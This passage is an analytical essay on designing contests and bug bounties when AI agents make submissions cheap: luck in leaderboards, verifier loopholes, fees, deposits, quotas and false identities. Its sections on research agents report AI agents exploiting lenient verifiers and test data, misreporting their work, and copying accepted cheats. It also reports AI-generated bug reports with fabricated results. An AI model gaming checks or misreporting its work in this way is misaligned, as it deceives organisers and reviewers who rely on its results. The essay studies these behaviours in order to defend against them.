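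To claim a record, a contestant had to beat the best existing score by 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and show with enough repeated runs that the improvement was unlikely to be luck. According to a guide to the rules on Mintlify, a documentation site, OpenAI would not automatically verify every submission but would check the top entries over time. Contestants had the data and the scoring program, so they could test their work before submitting it.

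OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 participants sent in over 2,000 submissions. That is about two each, which suggests that contestants filtered their attempts before submitting them. Even so, hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, and OpenAI could not inspect them all by hand without holding up the leaderboard. It used Codex, its coding agent, to build a triage bot that monitored new submissions and flagged them for human review. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, one training run costs $4. The organiser has to pay the same amount to repeat the run, and reading the code takes additional time.

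Many submissions made small changes to the leading entries. OpenAI found this useful in part, because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them. One record entry combined improvements from at least two earlier ones and then made a deeper model work. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* traces a later entry, which scored 1.073, to one direct predecessor and parts of two others. But this practice also produced many near duplicates that somebody had to check.

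When a submission broke the rules and scored unusually well, other contestants' agents sometimes adopted the idea and developed it further. An invalid submission that stays visible for long can therefore create much more work for the organiser than its own review. Contestants helped limit the damage by building tools that checked whether submissions followed the rules, and one used a coding agent to run a bulletin explaining the leading approaches. The official terms barred submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", but the vast majority of contestants said they had used agents.

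OpenAI considered the contest a success. Some of the best results came from careful tuning and new ways to compress a trained model, and others came from new ideas, such as a text encoding that handles capital letters separately. A second track rewarded interesting approaches even if they set no record. Half of its leaderboard entries beat the starting model, and the best scored 1.12. OpenAI credits agents with making speculative ideas much easier to try, which counts against Qiu and colleagues' assumption that AI helps only with routine work.

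This account comes from OpenAI, which organised the contest and sells the kind of agent that contestants used. It gives no figures for the number of invalid submissions, the cost of reviewing them or the number of attempts that contestants did not share. Because there was no cash prize, the contest also can't show whether spending rises to match the prize money.

It does suggest a way to bring the review cost back below the attempt cost. Suppose the organiser of the invented contest had a triage bot that cost $1 per submission and sent one in 20 to a person for the usual $50 review. The average review would cost $3.50, so checking all 10,000 attempts would cost $35,000 instead of $500,000. But the bot would have to be very reliable. If a tenth of the submissions were invalid and it missed 1% of those, ten would reach the leaderboard, where other agents could copy them.

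## Scoring many attempts without rewarding luck or loopholes

An organiser who picks the highest score out of thousands tends to pick good work, but that score may also be partly due to luck or a mistake in the verifier. Both problems get worse as the number of attempts grows.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose every attempt in a contest is equally good, but each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The noise might come from the choice of test examples or from a judge's mood. Luck alone then decides who wins the prize, and the winning score exceeds the attempt's true value by an average of about 1.5 units with 10 attempts, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000.

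Attempts usually differ in quality too. Let true quality vary across attempts with standard deviation t, and noise with standard deviation s. The variance of the scores is t² + s², and only t² of it comes from quality. If both follow normal distributions, an attempt that scores above the average is better than average by

t²/(t² + s²) × (its lead in score).

This is an average, and it applies to every attempt, including the winner. If t = s, half of the winner's lead is real. If contestants only make small changes to a leading entry, t might be a tenth of s, and then only 1% of the lead is real. In the table, s is one unit.

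| Attempts | Lead in score, t = 1 | Real lead, t = 1 | Lead in score, t = 0.1 | Real lead, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.038 |

In the invented contest, going from 100 agent attempts to 10,000 costs an extra $594,000 in attempts and reviews if contestants submit everything. If they are all making small changes to the same entry, the winner's score rises by 1.4 units, but its quality rises by only 0.013. Extra attempts look more worthwhile when breakthroughs are possible. If a few attempts are far better than the rest, quality no longer follows a normal distribution, and a very large lead probably reflects a real difference in quality because noise seldom produces one.

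Only noise that differs between attempts affects the ranking. Suppose a program correctly classifies about 90% of 10,000 test examples. The random choice of examples gives its score a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If a new version gives different answers on only 100 examples, most of that error is common to both scores, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.1 points. A small change is therefore easier to measure than a new method, but it must still improve the score by well over 0.1 points to be distinguishable from luck.

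### Keeping luck out of the ranking

The usual first defence is a hidden final test set, such as the half of the withheld ratings that decided the Netflix Prize. Contestants get no feedback from it during the contest, so they cannot tune their work to it. However, an organiser who scores 10,000 submissions on hidden data and pays the highest is still selecting on noise. Drawing on their experience of running the DREAM Challenges in biology and medicine, Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* that a good result is weaker evidence when there are hundreds of submissions. Requiring each contestant to choose one final submission before anyone sees the hidden scores reduces the problem. With 20 equally good finalists, the winner's luck averages 1.9 units, compared with 3.9 for 10,000 submissions.

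A cap on scored submissions also reduces luck, but slowly. Cutting 10,000 equally good submissions to 100 lowers the winner's luck only from 3.9 units to 2.5. The cap does more to limit what contestants can learn from the public leaderboard. Someone who sees a score for every submission can combine many that each got slightly lucky, and the luck adds up. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error of an ordinary public leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 10,000 submissions can distort it ten times as much as 100.

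Organisers can also round the published scores, so that contestants cannot respond to tiny differences. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism also withholds small gains. Suppose the score is an error rate and the organiser sets a step of one percentage point. A contestant's first submission has an error of 20.3%, which the leaderboard shows as 20%. The second has an error of 19.6%, which is less than a full point below 20%, so the leaderboard still shows 20%. The third has an error of 18.7%, which is more than a full point below 20%, so the leaderboard shows 19%.

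This rule limits what a contestant can learn, however many submissions they make. Call the step η. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so a contestant can see at most about 1/η improvements. Specifying which of k submissions produced them takes roughly (1/η) log k bits of information. With n test examples, luck can then distort the published score by about √(log k/(ηn)), and withholding small gains adds an error of up to η. The two are equal when

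η = (log k / n)^(1/3),

and the total error is of about this size.

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k, which raises this error by only about a quarter. But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. Ignoring constants, 10,000 submissions scored on 10,000 examples could still leave an error of about ten percentage points, and halving it would take eight times as many examples. Blum and Hardt also give a more practical version that doesn't require choosing a step. It publishes a score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on the contestant's previous best. This version resisted a deliberate attempt to inflate public scores, while Kaggle's method quickly lost accuracy. On submissions from a real Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle had.

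The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts, so a contestant with 100 accounts could multiply the data the organiser needs by 100. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this assumption by applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each contestant. In either form, contestants get no feedback on real gains smaller than the step. Parameter Golf's minimum improvement for a record had the same drawback.

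Rescoring the finalists on fresh data can correct much of the luck that remains. Suppose that t = s and the organiser receives 10,000 submissions. The submission with the highest score is on average 2.7 units better than a typical attempt. If the organiser rescores the top 20 on a new test set 16 times as large, which cuts the noise to a quarter, the new winner is about 3.5 units better than a typical attempt. The truly best submission of the 10,000 would be 3.9 units better. The second round adds only 3% to the amount of scoring, although the organiser has to obtain the new data.

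### Evidence from public leaderboards

Human contestants seem to have overfitted public leaderboards surprisingly little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two generally agreed well, whereas hidden scores should have been clearly worse if contestants had tuned their work to the public test data. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

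Most of the exceptions had badly designed tests. One contest used only 400 public test examples and 100 hidden ones. Another, on decoding brain activity, used recordings from different people for the public and hidden sets, so the two sets differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data does much good, and suggest that differences between the test data and the data a program is later used on may be a bigger problem.

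But contests pay by rank, and small errors in score can change ranks a great deal. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests in which public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.99. The winner was first on the public leaderboard in only 29 of them, and one winner had been 54th. The correlation is high because the submissions include many poor ones that are easy to tell apart. The leading entries are much closer in quality, so noise can decide their order.

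Kaggle's record may not apply to AI agents. Teams in Lemus and Marshall's sample made an average of 16.5 submissions each, and Kaggle limits how often people can submit. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) has no such limit. It gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning research tasks, shows them a validation score after every submission and keeps the test scores hidden. Models that submitted more did not get better hidden scores on average, though the correlation of −0.26 means little with so few models. In a sample of one model's research rounds, more than half only adjusted the settings of an existing method. Such rounds probably have a small t, so under the formula their gains call for particular caution.

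Lucky winners are harder to detect when contestants can choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average exceed its true value by about two standard deviations of the noise.

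Chatbot Arena could have removed most of this bias by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones. Singh and colleagues instead want it to publish every score and limit private tests to, for example, three at a time. The limit alone would do little, because a company could test three versions and then three more. They also object to unequal access to the test itself. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

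Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few votes. They also tested private versions themselves to measure the advantage. Chatbot Arena's organisers published a policy in December 2024 promising consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues say disparities continued. They accept that private testing can be done for good reasons, such as letting visitors try models still in development.

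### What a leaderboard does to effort

Hiding the scores would prevent contestants from tuning their work to the leaderboard, but it would also change how hard they work. A strong contestant may stop too early if they can't see that a rival is ahead, although seeing the scores may lead a weak contestant to give up because they have little chance.

Lemus and Marshall estimated the balance of these effects from the same 57 Kaggle contests, which offered an average prize of about $30,000. In their model, a contestant finishes one submission, sees the leaderboard, learns what another submission would cost and decides whether to continue. They inferred an average cost of $171 per submission from when contestants quit. They then used the model to simulate the same contests with the leaderboard hidden.

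The public leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the increase came from strong contestants staying longer, while weak ones left sooner. The leaderboard lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests. It helped more where a submission was expensive relative to the prize, and where strong contestants' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

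Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They randomly assigned 220 students to 44 ten-day contests of five people each, with a $50 gift card for the best predictions. Contests with a leaderboard received an average of 39 submissions, compared with eight for those without one, and their top scores were also higher. But the contests without a leaderboard seem to have given no feedback, so part of the difference may come from students not knowing their own scores.

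*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) models contests where each success comes at random. In this model, an organiser who wants the most total effort should withhold feedback at first and later reveal each success immediately. Contestants work throughout the first phase because they don't know whether they have succeeded. The prize works like a raffle, with more tickets for those who succeed early.

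A public leaderboard also lets organisers pay contestants before the contest ends. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, argue that a single final prize discourages early work because contestants expect many rival submissions to follow. Their simulations suggest that well-designed interim prizes could produce the same top score with about half the budget. Results from a student experiment also supported giving 30% of the prize money to the first person to reach a set score. But such a prize depends on the public score, so it can reward luck before the hidden test can correct for it.

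Cheap attempts weaken the case for a detailed leaderboard. In Lemus and Marshall's model, leaderboard information makes no difference if submissions are free, because everyone should then submit as often as possible. In the invented contest, agents lower the cost of an attempt from 1% of the prize to 0.01%. A leaderboard then probably increases effort less than it did on Kaggle, and the extra submissions give contestants more chances to tune their work to the public test. An organiser could publish scores once a week, or only when they improve by a clear margin.

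### Testing the verifier before launch

A loophole is a way to raise the score without doing what the organiser wants. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a loophole by accident, there is about a 10% chance that someone will find it in a contest with 100 attempts, and someone almost certainly will in a contest with 10,000. The submission that uses it may well come first. A larger test set averages out noise but does not remove the loophole, so the organiser also has to look for mistakes in the verifier.

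*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that search for solutions to research problems, and reports the system's failures in unusual detail. In the most autonomous mode, one agent chooses a problem and writes the verifier. Three checks then replace human approval, and a contest organiser could use the same checks.

The first check is to run the verifier on cases with known answers. It must give each valid solution its correct value and reject each invalid one, or at least score the invalid one no higher than the starting solution. The range of scores must also extend beyond the current record, or the verifier could not measure an improvement.

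Next, another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier will accept. The system reruns the verifier on each one and returns the task for repair if any passes. It keeps the files so that an organiser can replay them whenever the verifier changes. In each of three test runs, the agent tried 18 to 24 exploits, and the verifier rejected them all. The agent also checks whether the stated record is current. In the first run, it found a public solution of size 223, although the task gave the record as 215. Without that check, the system could have announced a discovery that somebody else had already published.

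For the final check, after the search, an agent that has never seen the verifier receives the problem and the best solution, writes its own checking program and compares the results. This can expose mistakes in the verifier, although both agents may misread an ambiguous problem in the same way. The attempts to fool the verifier cost between $0.89 and $1.90 per run in model usage, and the final check cost less than a dollar.

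All three checks missed one serious mistake. In the second run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent had entered the score range the wrong way round, so the verifier accepted the right solutions but ranked them backwards. A poor solution with 186 comparisons got the top score of 1, the record got 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have got 0.36. Nobody found a solution with 179, so the mistake did no damage. Ganesan now recommends checking that the better of two known valid solutions gets the higher score.

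A verifier can pass every known case and still be unreliable. In another task, agents searched telescope data for signs of planets. After several repairs, the verifier accepted 77 of 109 known planets and planet candidates, wrongly rejecting the other 32, and accepted none of 80 random fake claims. Zero acceptances out of 80 is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 3.7% for such fakes. At that rate, the verifier would accept 370 of 10,000 invalid submissions. The rate may be higher when contestants look for weaknesses in the verifier.

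Agents exploited lenient verifiers four times in Ganesan's work, usually within one round of the search. In one case, a formula that gave partial credit ranked an unconfirmed near-solution above a confirmed solution. In two of the four cases, the agents openly described the loophole in their notes or final message. Ganesan concludes that reading the notes takes little effort and can detect such problems, and that hidden data and tests with known cases worked better than instructions.

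### Agents that break the rules

Larger studies suggest that rule-breaking by research agents is common. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave six combinations of agent software and language model 50 research tasks each. They used other AI agents to search the records of the 300 runs for 14 kinds of integrity violation, from invented citations to tuning a method on test data. The search found 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Of these violations, 58% were misleading reports of the work or exaggerated contributions.

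For a contest, the most important problem is agents exploiting test data or the scoring program, which they did in 48% of the runs that had a score to improve. The rate was 88% on machine-learning tasks from MLE-Bench. Together, these figures imply a rate of only about 8% on mathematical problems from EinsteinArena, a site where AI agents compete. The researchers had deliberately left the hidden test files within reach and told the agents not to use them to develop a method. The high rate is therefore a reason to keep such files on a separate machine, but it does not show how often agents would get around that precaution.

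The detector makes mistakes too. On 60 runs that human experts had examined, 87% of its findings matched theirs, and it found 83% of the violations they had marked. At that accuracy, about 500 of the 3,964 findings could be false. An organiser could use such a detector to choose submissions for human review, but disqualifying people on its findings alone would be unfair.

Siow and colleagues also tried correcting agents while they worked. A monitoring agent pointed out violations and asked for repairs before the run could end. Remaining violations fell from an average of 14.9 per run to 9.4. The real improvement could be smaller, because the monitor and the final detector used the same model and may have missed the same violations.

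### How cheating spreads

Agents also learn from others' submissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

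Vaid then let teams of agents see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents also cheated when they worked alone and had no examples to copy. When these agents were told, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 without that sentence.

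Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Parameter Golf had a similar problem when agents built on high-scoring submissions that broke the rules. An organiser who discovers an invalid record should therefore remove its code from public view as well as change its label.

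Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six others' work. It rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds, even though the system had labelled nothing as accepted. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, so cheating carries over to new problems only in some settings.

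Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so an organiser should not rely on a model's reputation. The experiments probably encouraged cheating by making honest success impossible, whereas in most contests an agent can improve its score by doing better work. But Vaid's agents were teammates with no prize at stake, and contestants may have stronger reasons to copy the top-ranked entries.

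Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This gives organizers of contests with public leaderboards a strong reason to withhold the code behind an apparent best score until someone has checked it.

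## Limiting submissions and paying for their review

If the organiser pays the whole cost of reviewing submissions, contestants have little reason to hold back work that will probably fail.

Software maintainers know this problem well because many of their projects run bug bounties. A bounty pays anyone who reports a genuine security flaw, so reporters don't have to outdo one another. Finding even a plausible flaw used to take enough skill and time to keep the number of reports manageable.

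### What AI did to bug bounties

The curl project maintains free data-transfer software that runs in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Its bug bounty opened in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the project's founder, Stenberg (2026), announced that curl would stop paying at the end of January to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies".

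Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report typically took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, according to the website CoClaw. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. With 20 reports for every real vulnerability, the team spent 30 to 240 hours on review to find each one. At $50 an hour, that review would cost $1,500 to $12,000, while the average reward was about $1,150.

Closing the bounty reduced the number of reports substantially at first, but within months curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025. These reports were much better. In an April 2026 post, *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg reported that about 15 or 16% now described real vulnerabilities. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved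 AI.

Accurate reports can take longer to deal with than worthless ones. The curl team has to work out whether a defect endangers anyone and, if it does, write a fix and a public warning. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that this takes hours to days for each report. Almost all the vulnerabilities were minor. When Stenberg described the pressure on the team that spring, curl had last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023.

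Google's bounty for open-source software, launched in 2022, offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026 Google complained of reports that described imaginary or trivial flaws and began to require stronger proof (*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, CSO Online, 2026). Even so, on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", but not saying how many it had received.

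Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the programme stayed open to reports about Google's software supply chain, meaning how Google builds and distributes the software. Google would still handle earlier submissions and might accept some flaws through its cloud bounty. It referred other researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

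So in October 2026 a project that paid nothing was receiving mostly accurate reports, while a company that paid up to $31,337 was receiving mostly invalid ones. Money probably attracts people who submit anything that might earn a reward, but it can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, compared it with similar open-source programmes that also paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their reports stayed flat or declined slightly over the year before curl stopped paying. Stenberg did not know why curl had fared worse.

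Some larger programmes kept paying but cut their rewards. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now has a public bounty and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). GitHub presents the change as a way to give researchers a better experience (Cassell, 2026, *Next chapter*). The change also cut public rewards by at least 50%. The reward for a critical flaw fell from between $20,000 and $30,000 to $10,000 (Krčmář, *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*).

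Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser even more sharply, to a tenth of what they were. But it still pays up to $250,000 for a full-chain exploit, which combines several flaws into a complete attack. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026. Chrome's approach seems sensible if AI has made ordinary flaws easy to find and serious ones are still rare. But total payments don't show how many invalid reports Google had to read, so it is hard to say how well Google has coped.

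Stopping invalid reports does not help an organiser that receives more valid ones than it can handle. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions because researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*.

A correct report can also be useless because somebody else has already sent it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. He writes in *Moratorium* that language models have made his readers so productive that he can't keep up. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. He will not look at any report sent after 25 November 2026 until he has published an updated list of known errors for the book it concerns.

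### Fees

An organiser can make contestants pay for the review they ask for. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search model, contestants who submit every attempt send in W/c of them, where W is the prize and c is the attempt cost. A fee of f per submission raises the cost of each to c + f, so the number falls to

W/(c + f).

In the invented contest, W is $100,000 and an attempt with an AI agent costs $10. A $50 fee cuts submissions from 10,000 to about 1,667. The fees bring in $83,000, which is what the reviews cost. The table shows the effect of different fees, with the same exponential distribution of values as before.

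| Fee | Submissions | Review cost | Fees collected | Value of the winning submission | Organiser's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $981,000 | $381,000 |
| $10 | 5,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $912,000 | $612,000 |
| $50 | 1,667 | $83,000 | $83,000 | $802,000 | $702,000 |
| $200 | 476 | $24,000 | $95,000 | $677,000 | $648,000 |

The best fee in this example equals the review cost. A lower fee means the organiser subsidises submissions that are not worth reviewing, and a higher fee discourages some that are.

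The fee matters much less if contestants can test their own work, because each of the 20 contestants then submits only their best attempt and they pay $1,000 in fees in total. A fee also gives contestants a reason to build their own test if they can do so cheaply, which would reduce submissions below 1,667.

The fee gives the organiser the same net gain as cutting the prize to $16,700. With the fee, contestants pay for the reviews but compete for a larger prize.

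Fees and prize cuts have different effects when some contestants are more careful than others. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for each valid report, and two people each spend $10 preparing a report. The careful person's reports are valid 90% of the time, while the careless person submits whatever an agent produces, which is valid 5% of the time.

| Rule | Careless reporter's expected profit | Careful reporter's expected profit |
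|---|---|---|
| $1,000 reward, no charge | $40 | $890 |
| Reward cut to $500 | $15 | $440 |
| $50 fee | −$10 | $840 |
| $100 deposit, lost if the report is invalid | −$55 | $880 |

Halving the reward costs the careful reporter $450, but the careless one still makes a profit. To make careless reports unprofitable, the organiser would have to cut the reward below $200, and few people would then spend days on a difficult flaw. The fee discourages the careless reporter and costs the careful one much less.

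Stenberg considered charging a fee but decided to drop the bounty instead. Taking payments from people in many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputes add work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real problems. He did not rule out charging one in the future.

A contestant who has to submit 100 attempts to find out which is best would pay $5,000 in fees. A company can afford that more easily than a student, even if both have the same chance of winning. If the organiser charges more than a review costs, contestants may also suspect it of making money from hopeless submissions.

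### Deposits

A refundable deposit costs careful contestants less than a fee. If the organiser keeps a $100 deposit when a submission is invalid, someone whose submissions are valid 5% of the time loses an average of $95 per submission, while someone whose submissions are valid 90% of the time loses $10. In a contest, the organiser should return the deposit for any valid submission, even one that doesn't win, because otherwise almost everyone would lose it, as they would a fee.

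The rules then have to define "valid" carefully. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that the curl project received in one batch in November 2026. They came from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an AI service that looks for flaws in open-source software, which the project had signed up for. The curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities and judged another 36 findings to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

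If each of those reports had required a $100 deposit, refundable only for a vulnerability, the sender would have lost $4,000. If the project had also refunded deposits for ordinary bugs, the sender would have lost $400. Refunding deposits only for vulnerabilities would discourage people from reporting defects that curl wants to fix, but refunding them for ordinary bugs too would do little to reduce the number of minor reports, which make up most of curl's work.

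Deposits cost honest contestants more when the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one valid submission in ten, the careful reporter's average loss rises from $10 to $19. Honest contestants may also not trust an organiser that keeps the money whenever it rejects something. The organiser could reassure them by adding forfeited deposits to the prize or donating the money to charity.

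Duplicates are harder to deal with. Reporters can't know what others have submitted in private, so keeping the deposit on a duplicate would punish them for bad luck. But if the organiser returns the deposit, people can keep sending flaws that a popular tool has also found for everyone else. Publishing what is already known, as Knuth plans to do, lets people check before they submit. In a contest, though, publishing submissions would also give rivals the solutions.

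### Quotas

A quota limits each person's submissions without charging a fee. In June 2026 Apple limited how many vulnerability reports a researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit, which Apple hasn't disclosed, reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again, although they can ask for an exception. According to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026), Apple can also pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send AI findings they haven't tested. It can remove the researcher from the programme after more than two pauses.

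Apple's limit soon delayed the report of a real flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, said ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 potential problems in Apple's macOS in three weeks. It reached the limit and at first couldn't report a flaw in screen sharing that could expose protected data. Apple later contacted the company, investigated the flaw and credited Bynario's founder when it announced the fix.

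curl uses a similar limit for proposed code changes. In October 2026 it reduced the number that any contributor can have open to two, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains. A limit on open submissions costs careful contributors less than a limit on the total, because they can send another as soon as the project has dealt with one. It also means that the queue can't grow beyond the limit multiplied by the number of people. But everyone has to wait longer if reviewers are slow.

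In the invented contest, a quota of 83 submissions per person would hold the total to about the same number as the $50 fee, since 20 contestants could send at most 1,660. But the organiser would have to pay the $83,000 for review, and most of the prize would become profit for the contestants. Each would spend $830 on attempts for a one-in-20 chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000, leaving an average profit of $4,170. That profit would attract more entrants, some of whom might be fake identities.

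### False identities

The quota gives contestants a reason to register under several names. If one of the 20 contestants opens a second account and submits another 83 attempts, their chance of winning rises from one in 20 to two in 21. After paying for the attempts, they expect to make about $3,700 more. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. With the $50 fee, a second account doesn't give this advantage, because each submission costs the same under any name.

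Bans have the same weakness. Before ending the bounty, Stenberg banned people who sent worthless AI reports, but they could return with a new account the next day, according to the Linux news site LWN. He also added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after the first few reports nobody admitted using it.

A quota is therefore only as strong as the identity check behind it. If a new account costs g and allows k submissions, a contestant can always buy more submissions at

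g/k each.

Submissions cost nothing if accounts are free. If an account costs $1 and allows five submissions, each submission costs 20 cents. The account would have to cost $250 to discourage submissions as much as a $50 fee per submission does.

Checking passports or requiring a university address makes false accounts harder to create, but it also excludes some honest people and is awkward for contests in which AI agents register themselves. Research funders can limit submissions more easily because their applicants usually have an employer who can confirm who they are. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year from September 2025. A researcher with more than six good ideas has to choose among them or let colleagues lead some of the projects.

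Some organisers require computing work instead of a fee. EinsteinArena makes an AI agent solve a computational puzzle before it can register. Solving such a puzzle takes effort, but checking the answer takes almost none, and the entrant needs no bank account or proof of identity. If every submission in the invented contest required $50 of computing, the number of submissions would again fall to about 1,667. But the organiser would have no fee income to pay for the reviews, so its net gain would be $619,000 instead of $702,000. A contestant with cheap access to computers would also pay less than everyone else.

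How much a contestant can gain from false identities depends on how the organiser divides the prize. Suppose the budget of $100,000 pays for ten equal prizes, and one contestant has the best solution by enough that slightly different versions of it would also beat every other entry. They can submit ten versions under ten names and collect the whole $100,000. With a single prize for the best submission, the other nine versions earn nothing. A single prize removes this reason for using false names, although false names still help a contestant get around a quota.

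Ties bring the problem back if the organiser chooses at random among submissions with the top score, because every extra account is then another chance to win. The Netflix Prize avoided this by awarding ties to the earlier submission. The Swiss National Science Foundation sometimes draws lots among grant proposals that fall exactly on its funding line, as Valvassori Bolgè notes. It can do this more safely than an open contest because it knows who its applicants are. However, this lottery doesn't reduce the number of reviews, since the foundation has to assess the proposals before it knows which are tied.

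### Requiring a working demonstration

Organisers can also refuse to look at a submission until the contestant has shown that it works. Apple requires a working exploit or a reliable demonstration, with numbered steps for reproducing the problem. In March, Google tightened its rules and asked for evidence such as a fix that the affected project had already accepted, or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software by feeding it unexpected inputs.

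Producing a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, so requiring one discouraged people who were only guessing. Stenberg writes that it now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement is therefore easier to meet for honest and careless contestants alike. It still helps reviewers, who can run a demonstration instead of working through pages of explanation.

The organiser has to run the demonstration, because a contestant can invent the results. In one report that Stenberg has used as an example, the function said to be at fault did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the record of the debugging session was made up.

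A working demonstration may still show something unimportant. Many recent reports to curl describe unexpected behaviour that does happen, but with combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. curl can't ignore the minor vulnerabilities among them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if the project refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and somebody else may list it. A contest organiser has more freedom and can set a minimum improvement in advance, as OpenAI did for Parameter Golf.

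Automatic tests can reject a lot of poor work before a person sees it. When curl ended its bounty, Stenberg wrote that proposed code changes were much less of a problem than vulnerability reports, because the changes had to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone needed to spend time on them. Nine months later, the project was limiting code changes too. The number of changes involving AI had risen steeply, and some contributors didn't seem to understand the code their agents had written.

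### Letting an AI reviewer look first

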